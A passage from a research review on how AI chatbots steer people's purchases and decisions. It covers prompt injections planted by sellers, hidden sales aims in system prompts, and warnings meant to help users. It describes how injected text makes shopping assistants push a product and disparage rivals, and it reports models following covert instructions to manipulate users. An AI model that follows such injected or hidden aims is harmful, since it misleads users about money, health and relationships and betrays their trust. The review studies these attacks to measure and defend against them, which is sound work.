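Even small gains might be worth paying for. Lin and colleagues compare the cost with the price of online adverts and estimate that a supplier would break even after at most about three extra mentions. They seem to count the cost of scoring only one version of a question, but scoring all 6,144 versions on the cheap model in their example would cost only about 37 cents.

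### What 845 people said they would buy

For the experiment with people, Lin and colleagues chose six products and, for each, an original prompt and its altered version. They divided 845 people in the US into 12 groups, one for each prompt. Participants imagined shopping for the product, read the suggested prompt and a chatbot's answer, and said which brand they would pick. Each person in a group saw a different answer, and the target brand appeared in these answers at the same rate as in the model's full set of 1,000. The results therefore reflect both how often the model named the brand and how people reacted.

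| Product | Would pick the target brand | Change in points | Noticed the brand among the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% → 57.1% | +32.1 | 33.8% → 80.0% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% → 41.4% | +30.8 | 22.7% → 58.6% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% → 40.3% | +26.1 | 38.0% → 58.4% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% → 39.1% | +15.2 (not significant) | 46.2% → 78.2% |
| Games console | 0% → 11.2% | +11.2 | 18.3% → 64.8% |
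| Laptop | 5.3% → 7.1% | +1.8 (not significant) | 61.3% → 74.3% |

The results for laptops and internet providers weren't statistically significant. There is little sign of any effect for laptops, but the rise for internet providers was larger than the significant one for consoles. With only about 70 people in each group, the true effect for internet providers could be anywhere from roughly zero to 30 points.

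People often noticed a brand without picking it. The altered console prompt raised the share who noticed the brand by 46.5 percentage points, but the share who would pick it by only 11.2. Many people probably know which console they want before they ask, while few have a preferred parcel company. Counting a model's brand mentions is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they would buy.

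Participants were also slightly less likely to pick the target brand the later it appeared in the answer, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The altered prompts didn't seem odd to participants. Ratings of the original and altered prompts, or of the answers to them, were statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons on qualities such as clarity and apparent bias. In a few of the others, people rated the altered version more favorably. But each participant saw only one version, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed the changed words if they had seen both.

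The effects in the table are much larger than a typical altered prompt would produce, because the researchers chose pairs with a large increase in mentions, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody spent money or received a product. Participants had to imagine accepting the suggested prompt, so the study doesn't show how often people would use one. Nobody asked a second question, and the answers came from small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, which are much less capable than current chatbots.

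### A chatbot with orders to sell

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, tested a GPT-4 assistant with instructions to sell. It asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one of two products. The experiment showed that such steering was possible, but choosing between two products is much simpler than choosing from a shop's whole catalogue.

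In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people in the US who read e-books to each choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

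One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which fetched five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Group | How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Top positions on each page of results | 22.4% |
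| Chat placement | First position in the chatbot's list, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | A system prompt that told the model to push sponsored books in descriptions it wrote itself | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | A system prompt that told the model to push sponsored books without raising suspicion | 40.7% |

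Among people using the same chat window, the rate was 61.2% with the instruction and 26.8% without it. This gives a steering effect of 34.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 43. Switching from search to chat without the instruction added only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. The near-tripling in the paper's abstract comes from comparing 61.2% with 22.4%, the rates for two groups that differed in both the interface and the instruction.

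Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the persuading chatbots also wrote their own descriptions, while the placement chatbot used the catalogue's. A chatbot that wrote its own fair descriptions of all five books would have been a better control.

Slanted wording seems to affect choices even when a model writes all the descriptions. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 529 people in total, that varied only how a model's explanation described a product's sustainability. With a plain statement, people chose the sustainable product about as often as chance would predict. Describing the benefits of choosing it, or saying that other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% share to 67%, or a 20% share to 33%. All the explanations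 described a verified property of the product, so the effect didn't depend on false claims.

The models in the e-book study may have been more likely to hide a sponsorship than a real shop's chatbot would be, because the system prompt for the unlabelled persuasion groups stated that participants had consented to being deceived. A real shop couldn't truthfully include that statement.

With the ordinary persuasion prompt, 47.6% of GPT-5.2's customers chose a sponsored book, compared with 67.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's. However, each model had only about 80 customers in each group, and none of the differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

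The "Sponsored" label came with a drop of 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the label may have helped somewhat or not at all. The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so they didn't randomly assign people from the same pool to labelled and unlabelled persuasion.

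These results cover only steering by an operator's instruction, which the models almost always followed. They used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. A sentence on a web page would probably be less effective, partly because the system prompt repeated its sales instruction several times and told the model which book to promote in each set.

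### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed bias marked the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues combined the two answers into a detection score, which is the share of a person's marked books that were sponsored, or zero if the person reported no bias.

| Group | Reported bias | Average detection score |
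|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion group noticed anything. Those who did marked the right books with an average accuracy of 80.1%. The group's score of 17.9% is the product of these two figures.

Some reports of bias were probably guesses. In the search group, people who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from marking books at random. If about a tenth of people report bias regardless of what they are shown, then the 22.3% who reported it in the persuasion group overstates how many noticed the sales talk.

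Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but its bias harder to detect. Compared with chat placement, the chatbot with concealment still increased sponsored choices by 13.8 points and the detection score by 5.9. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported bias.

The survey asked about bias, not sponsorship, which may explain why the score for labelled persuasion was surprisingly low even though every sponsored book was labelled. Someone could read the label, decide that the advice was fair anyway, and truthfully answer no. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

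### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

The participants could then keep their book or take one dollar instead. After that, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
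| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The groups did not differ significantly in their first choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people who had only gone along with the sales talk should have been more willing to take the money. The data do make it unlikely that persuasion left people much less attached to their books. The persuasion group kept their books 7.4 percentage points more often than the placement group, with an interval from about −2 to 17.

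However, a good sales pitch can also make someone overvalue a book, and the participants made both choices before reading theirs. Both groups were almost equally confident that the book would suit them, at 3.8 out of 5, but this rating was also a prediction.

Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They evidently didn't care much which book they got, which may have made them easier to steer. If people in each group kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23% of the persuasion group would have chosen a sponsored book and turned down a dollar for it, compared with 8% of the placement group. By that stricter measure, the steering effect would be about 15 percentage points instead of 34.

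After reading the explanation, 26 of the about 152 people in the persuasion group who had kept their book, or roughly one in six, changed their minds and took the dollar, compared with 10 out of 133 in the search group. The persuasion group's share was probably higher among people whose book was sponsored, because the 152 include others who had no particular reason to reconsider. Most people still kept their book, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot had wronged them.

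After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't supply the e-books, so they paid participants the price of the chosen book instead. Participants had therefore made their decisions believing they would get the book.

### Playing down the rivals

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues used three models to check every book description for 11 tactics. Six tactics promoted a book, such as praising it or linking it to the customer's tastes, and five put the customer off, such as adding caveats or describing the book in a single dull sentence. They then tested which tactics predicted that a customer would choose a sponsored book.

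Caveats about the rival books were the strongest predictor of a customer choosing a sponsored book. If a chatbot went from treating all the books alike to adding caveats to every rival and never to the sponsored book, the statistical model would predict a rise of 20.9 percentage points in the chance of a sponsored choice. The predicted rise was 18.9 points for dull descriptions of the rivals and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored book to the customer's tastes. Outright false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare.

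These figures are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the sales instruction but each chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation. Suppose a customer asks for a slow-burning mystery, and the sponsored book is the only one on the list. Even an honest chatbot would point out that the other four books don't fit, and the customer would probably choose the sponsored one without any persuasion. Conversations like this would make caveats about the other books look more effective than they are.

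The analysis could have missed an effect of praise, because the chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, leaving hardly any without praise for comparison. To test the tactics properly, researchers would have to tell some chatbots only to praise the sponsored book and others only to play down its rivals.

The tactics help explain why concealed persuasion was weaker. When the system prompt told chatbots to avoid suspicion, they gave rivals dull descriptions much less often and used somewhat fewer caveats. Differences in tactics accounted for 11.8 points of the 20.5-point gap between ordinary and concealed persuasion.

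If playing down rivals works better than praise, the most important line in the 2025 shoe prompt may have been the one telling ChatGPT to describe Nike and other brands as inferior. A shopper might distrust a paragraph that calls an unknown shoe the best in the world, but accept a mild criticism of a rival, such as "some runners find these narrow," because a careful adviser might say that about any shoe.

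### What people do after a real recommendation

Everyone in the e-book experiment had to choose a book, whereas people who ask a chatbot about products at home can buy nothing or read reviews first. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand that a person hadn't recently searched for or visited, the researchers compared that person's browsing over the next seven days with their browsing two to four weeks earlier.

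| In the following week, the person | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a page for the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The increases were two to three times as large as those after a passing mention. Similar brands that the same answer didn't name gained much less, which suggests people weren't simply doing more shopping that week. But the researchers didn't control which brands the chatbots recommended, so someone who already had a brand in mind might have steered the conversation towards it and looked it up afterwards.

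Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures this kind of behaviour, and they don't disclose how many people they followed. They couldn't see purchases, and nothing suggests that anyone had planted the recommendations. The study is still a useful check on the laboratory results. A recommendation was followed by about one extra visit to a retailer's page per hundred cases, far below the 34-point shift among people who had to pick a book in the laboratory. The two figures measure different things, but the laboratory figure clearly isn't a forecast of sales.

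### Planted text and simulated shoppers

No published experiment seems to have traced an outsider's planted text through to a real person's purchase. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest, but its customers were all language models playing a role. In the study, a seller could write only the material attached to its own product and knew nothing about the customer. An assistant running on GPT-5 read this material, could look up the customer's notes or history, and recommended one of three products to the customer, who then decided.

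The full injection instructed the assistant to keep the seller's product in focus, connect it to the information it had about the customer, and offer help with the next step. The researchers tested it in three simulated environments, with six models acting as customers. Purchases of the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations of environment and model. The average purchase rate rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in one environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

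The researchers also tested parts of the injection separately. These are the results from the first environment, with GPT-5 playing the customer as well:

| What the planted text asked for | Assistant recommended the product | Customer chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 11.8% |
| Focus on the product | 81.3% | 43.8% |
| Focus and offers of help | 97.9% | 34.0% |
| Focus and reasons that fit the customer | 93.1% | 79.9% |
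| All three | 100% | 88.2% |

With an injected prompt to focus on the product and offer help, the assistant recommended the product almost every time, but only about a third of customers chose it. A prompt to give reasons suited to the customer led to more than twice as many sales, yet it would have rated lower in a study that measured only the assistant's answers.

In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues showed simulated customers 43 saved recommendations of each type. The customers accepted 55.8% of those that focused only on the product and 90.7% of those that also gave fitting reasons. Making the product-only recommendations longer raised acceptance only to 60.5%. The customers never accepted recommendations that described a setup that didn't match their needs.

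Part of the gain may come from better service. Without the injection, the assistant in the first two environments almost never used what it knew about the customer to explain why a product would fit. With the injection, it gave such explanations, but only for the seller's product. The gain was smallest in the third environment, where the assistant already gave personal reasons without being asked. A fairer comparison would include an assistant that gave personal reasons for whichever product suited the customer best.

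The study also did little to test the earlier steps. The researchers did not try to get the text past defences, and they adapted known forms of injection for a model that is no longer among the strongest. Every product met the customer's basic requirements, even when it was worse or more expensive than its rivals. The injection worked less well for those weaker products, but it still led to some purchases of them in each environment.

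One part of the study used 25 tasks unrelated to shopping to test whether the influence lasted over conversations of up to five exchanges. The assistant encouraged simulated users to do things such as attend an event or take on unpaid work, and the users could object. With the injection, the assistant supported the outsider's goal in at least two separate replies in 11 conversations, up from 7 without it. The users fully agreed in 6 conversations, up from 2. Salvi and colleagues tested only a single shopping session, and Lin and colleagues only a single answer, so we don't know whether a slanted answer still affects what a real person buys a week later.

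## Effects on financial, health, political and personal decisions

In three studies, researchers gave a chatbot a hidden aim and measured how people's views changed on subjects such as investments, supplements, public policy and quarrels with friends. The researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions themselves, so the results estimate how much a chatbot changes users' views once it is following an injected prompt. They don't measure how often an outsider's text would reach a chatbot, or how often the chatbot would follow it.

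### A trial with 233 people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to work through three imaginary problems with GPT-4o. Some participants got financial problems and others emotional ones. Each problem had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful.

In one financial problem, the user wanted a fitness tracker for at most $150. The best option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews averaging 4.7 out of 5. The manipulative agents promoted one that cost $130, had no reviews, and could only be pre-ordered from the maker's website. In one emotional problem, the user had fallen out with a close friend. The best option was to talk it through constructively, but the manipulative agents promoted confronting the friend and venting.

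Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, chatted with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three agents:

- The neutral agent's instructions were to help the user find the most suitable option.
- The agent with a hidden aim had instructions to steer the user away from the best option while appearing neutral. It would earn 100 points if the user preferred the promoted option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best.
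- The agent with added tactics had the same aim and a list of 11 psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. The table shows how choices changed during the conversation.

| Change in choice | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
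| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Financial: stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: stayed with the best option | 37.6% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| Emotional: stayed with a harmful option | 21.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

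The hidden aim increased moves to a harmful option by 33.1 percentage points in financial problems and 29.5 in emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial percentages, but these match its detailed results. The researchers express the size of the effect as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The hidden aim alone had an effect size of 0.68 for both financial and emotional problems. With tactics, the effect sizes were 0.64 for financial problems and 0.67 for emotional ones.

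These figures count a move to any harmful option, including from one harmful option to another, so they don't quite measure steering toward the promoted option. The ratings of that option are more direct evidence. With the hidden aim alone, its average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0 in financial problems and from 5.8 to 7.2 in emotional ones. With the neutral agent, it rose from 5.5 to 5.7 in financial problems and fell from 6.1 to 5.8 in emotional ones.

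The word "harmful" is also debatable for some of the emotional problems. For a user who felt insecure about their appearance, one option labelled harmful was to take a break by watching favourite shows or seeing friends, which may not be a serious mistake.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people easier to steer, and reported that those with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. But they tested 27 characteristics in each of the two domains, and only two of the 54 results were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the study is weak evidence about who is most at risk.

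### Why a bare aim matters for cheap injection

The psychological tactics made no detectable difference. In financial problems, the agent given tactics moved people to a harmful option 1.8 percentage points less often than the agent given only the aim. Each agent's rate comes from 114 decisions, so the true difference could easily be a dozen points in either direction. The tactics could help somewhat, but the agent was clearly effective without them.

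This suggests that an attacker using lightweight injection doesn't have to be good at persuasion. The hidden-aim prompt added only a few ordinary sentences to the neutral one, and GPT-4o generated its own arguments. If the same is true of planted text, the maker of the Tarn grinder would only have to state what it wanted, and the model would generate reasons that appealed to Priya.

The conditions were more favourable to manipulation than a web page would offer, though. The agent's standing instructions included the aim, listed every option and identified the best one. All three agents also knew the user's personality traits. A sentence in a blog post about descaling can't identify the rival grinders Priya will consider, although her assistant might find them by searching.

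It is also slightly unclear whether the agent without tactics was given only an aim. According to the paper's description of its methods, both manipulative agents reasoned about the user's vulnerabilities, but in the published prompts, only the agent with tactics is told to do this.

### Policy, finance and health in three countries

Google DeepMind tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on far more people, 10,101 in total. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

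In the policy studies, people considered a national proposal, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but with more risks. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their view again.

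About a third of the participants learned from cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In half of these conversations, the model had only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the other half, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear.

The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards favoured. A view that was neutral or already on that side counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Participants could then take actions they believed were real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts, and a dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

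| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% † | 49% † |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% † | 56% † |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% † | 40% † |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preferred fund flipped | 35% | 62% † | 65% † |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% † | 49% † |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
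| Finance: invested extra bonus | 52% | 60% † | 62% † |
| Health: preferred supplement flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% † |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% † | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of a flip were more than three times as high as with the cards. In policy, it changed views and increased signatures, but the rise in donations wasn't significant. In health, neither version of the model affected what people did. The version with only a covert goal strengthened preferences less often than the cards did.

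With manipulative cues, the model flipped 55% of opposing views on supplements and 49% on policy. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, says the model was least effective on health, which is true in comparison with the cards. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, so the model's low score for health doesn't mean that people resist a chatbot's advice about supplements.

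The model also seems to have conversed less well about health. When it was given only a covert goal, its average rating for how knowledgeable it seemed was 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick more rigidly to the information in its instructions.

The cards were one-sided, so the table doesn't compare slanted advice with neutral advice. A neutral chatbot would probably have produced fewer flips than the cards, so the comparison may understate the effect of a hidden aim. But part of the chatbot's advantage over the cards may come from the conversation itself. In finance, for example, people could ask the model to explain technical details. Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent was a better control for this.

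### How often a model manipulates and how far people change

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). They treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, so they consider frequent attempts a problem even when the attempts fail.

To measure the chatbot's propensity to manipulate, another language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when its instructions asked for them and 8.8% when they didn't. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups of users.

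In finance, the instruction to use cues significantly affected only one of four outcomes, the strengthening of preferences. This supports Sabour and colleagues' finding that an aim is often enough. In health, however, the version with cues did better on both measures of belief. This could be because of the cues themselves or because the other version was instructed not to deceive. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance or health conversations, so they can't tell which.

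In policy conversations, people changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The language model that produced them was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Such errors could hide a real relationship between particular cues and people's choices, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30.3% and 8.8%.

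A low count of manipulative phrases in a chatbot test is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot isn't steering people, because a calm, factual argument for the wrong investment fund might contain none.

### Differences between countries

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In the policy and health studies, people in India were more likely to take actions such as donating or paying for a trial, even though fewer strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

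However, these comparisons don't show where people are easiest to influence, because they combine everyone in a country, including the third who saw only cards. A higher donation rate in India could mean that the model was more persuasive there or that people there were more willing to donate. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country. The researchers are still right to warn against applying results from one country to another.

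### Everyday advice from an agent with a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more personal questions. They asked 1,035 people in the UK and the US to pick a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) later adapted one of the study's agents to test warnings for users.

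Some agents had a harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments or dependence on the chatbot. Others had a benevolent aim or gave balanced advice. The agents with an aim could pick from a few suggested tactics at every turn of the conversation, so this study doesn't show what effect an aim would have without those suggestions.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, and a repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same figure. This average includes people who had a neutral agent and counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't measure how far the agents steered people. When movements in opposite directions cancel out, the average change appears to be only about three points, based on the standardised effect of 0.148 and the spread of 22.4 points.

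The best evidence of steering is that giving the agent a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people shifted towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). The effect compared with neutral advice would be smaller if the comparison group included people whose agent had a benevolent aim, because those agents pushed people the other way.

Like the Google DeepMind studies, this study found that manipulative language was a poor predictor of how much a conversation affected people. Shen and colleagues scored every conversation on nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Only one, an overall rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved. The correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

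No one knows how long the changes lasted. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change in ratings may have been temporary compliance.

### From stated views to lasting decisions

The three studies differ in how closely they approach a real decision.

| Study | Belief or choice | Stakes | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
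| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of options, treated as choices | Hypothetical | Right after the chat |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Stated views, then actions | Small bonuses and actions that people believed were real | Right after the chat |
| Shen and colleagues | Agreement with a statement | None | Right after the chat |

Only Akbulut and colleagues measured both views and actions, and the actions changed less. On policy, the model with manipulative cues raised flips in opinion by 18 points compared with the cards, but it raised petition signatures by only 7 points and donations by less than 3. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the flips cover only people who started on the other side. Even so, a large change in people's stated views could lead to a much smaller change in their actions.

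The clearest effect on monetary decisions was in finance, where the share of people who invested their extra bonus rose by up to 10 percentage points. But the measure seems to count anyone who backed their own final plan, whether or not it matched the model's advice. The extra bonus was £1 in the UK and $1 in the US, and if invested it would double if the plan did well and halve if it did badly. If both outcomes were equally likely, investing would make money on average whichever fund someone preferred. The increase may therefore show that the conversation made people more confident, rather than that they followed the advice.

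The e-book experiment is closer to an actual choice because people picked a product they expected to receive, but it also involved only a few dollars. People deciding what to do with their savings might check a chatbot's advice more carefully, which would reduce the effect. They might also be more distressed than the participants in these studies. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme situations, so the results could underestimate the effect on vulnerable people.

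None of the three studies followed people after the session. Doing so is difficult because researchers who deceive participants are ethically required to tell them the truth at the end, so a survey a month later would measure the effect of that explanation as well as the manipulation. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so changes of this kind can last. But an argument against a false belief may have a more lasting effect than a slanted argument, because people can later compare the slanted one with other sources.

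This gap in the evidence matters more for some decisions than for others. If someone orders the fitness tracker during the chat, only the immediate effect matters. But a chatbot that changes someone's opinion of a policy in March will affect their vote in November only if the change lasts or the chatbot keeps repeating the argument.

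## Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

Someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot sees a fluent reply, but not the planted text or what the model would have written without it. If Priya's assistant recommends the Tarn, saying it grinds evenly and fits in a small kitchen, the reply may look exactly like honest advice.

People can sense that something is off without being able to name what the answer promoted, and they can name it without resisting it. In the e-book experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, most people did not notice the steering even when every sponsored book was labeled. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly identified the steering still often picked the promoted option.

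The studies of people in this section cover only the last step, which is how a slanted answer affects a person's judgement or choice. The researchers wrote the slanted answers themselves or instructed a model to produce them, so no outsider had to inject a prompt.

### How people explain what they see

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who used chatbots regularly. Each person read 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. The interviewers asked whether anything in the replies felt manipulative, without saying that either one was. This is easier than spotting a slanted answer in ordinary use, where there is no neutral reply to compare it with.

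In the scenario closest to product promotion, a user asked what colour of light would help them sleep. The manipulative reply answered and then listed night lights with their prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed the manipulation, largely because the user hadn't asked for products. Priya wouldn't have that clue, because she asks which grinder to buy and expects the answer to name one.

Participants found it harder to spot manipulation that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation. Some mistook praise for politeness, while others considered only whether the chatbot had completed the task. One participant, who rated her knowledge of AI at two out of five, called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact". Another was touched by a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication, but felt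 deceived when she read the neutral version.

Noticing the manipulation didn't always lead people to reject it. One participant knew that a flattering estimate of their IQ was too high and preferred it anyway. With the night lights, however, only one of the 31 people who noticed the promotion preferred the reply containing it.

The interviewers also asked who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it gave academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

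None of the scenarios involved an outsider so, unsurprisingly, people didn't blame one. But someone who encounters a real injection might make the same assumption. If Priya noticed that her assistant kept recommending the Tarn, she might conclude that its developer was selling advertising. She would then have no reason to suspect the blog post or check her saved memories for a planted note.

### Warnings from a cartoon dog

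Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings help people during a conversation. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people in the US planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation in two conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to use a manipulative technique in 10 of its 28 replies across both conversations, such as flattering the user, describing one brand more warmly than another or claiming to have human memories. Participants then accepted or declined the model's suggestion, or chose between two named options.

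The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group got no warnings. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative techniques before they started, and one of these also wrote an example. The other two groups had a cartoon dog on the screen that barked when a separate model detected manipulation. The warning showed the suspected type of manipulation and a question to think about. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

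Everyone could also flag messages they found manipulative. The table shows the average share of scripted messages that people flagged and the average share of steered choices in which they followed the model's steering.

| Group | Flagged the manipulation | Followed the steering |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
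| Dismissable warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged none of the scripted messages, and the differences in flagging between groups weren't statistically significant. Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the steering, and the reduction was 18 percentage points. But people who got these warnings were no more likely to say afterwards that the conversation had been manipulative.

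In the groups with the dog, flagging may be a poor measure of what people noticed, because there seems little point in flagging a message the dog has just barked at. But that wouldn't explain why their later reports of manipulation also didn't rise. They may have taken the warning as a reason to look at the options again without deciding that the chatbot was manipulating them.

All four warned groups followed the steering less often than the unwarned group, but 30 people per group is too few to rank the four designs reliably. The two groups with the dog didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that having to type a response makes a warning less useful.

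Choosing a hotel was the task closest to a shopping decision. GPT-4o described one hotel as a boutique gem in two or three warm sentences and gave the other one plain sentence. The favoured hotel had lower Google ratings and cost more, and participants could look up both. Half of the unwarned group (15 people) chose it, compared with 13% (four people) of those given warnings they could dismiss. Participants did not have to pay for the room they chose.

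The experiment had no group that planned the same trip with an unslanted chatbot. People would presumably have accepted some of the model's suggestions anyway, so the 71.7% doesn't measure the effect of steering. The 18-point drop measures the effect of the warnings, but we can't tell what share of the steering they removed.

### Showing people the tactics

DISARM, an interface built by Smith and colleagues, gives much more detailed warnings. They tested it on 488 people in the US who asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for everyday advice. The model had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM.

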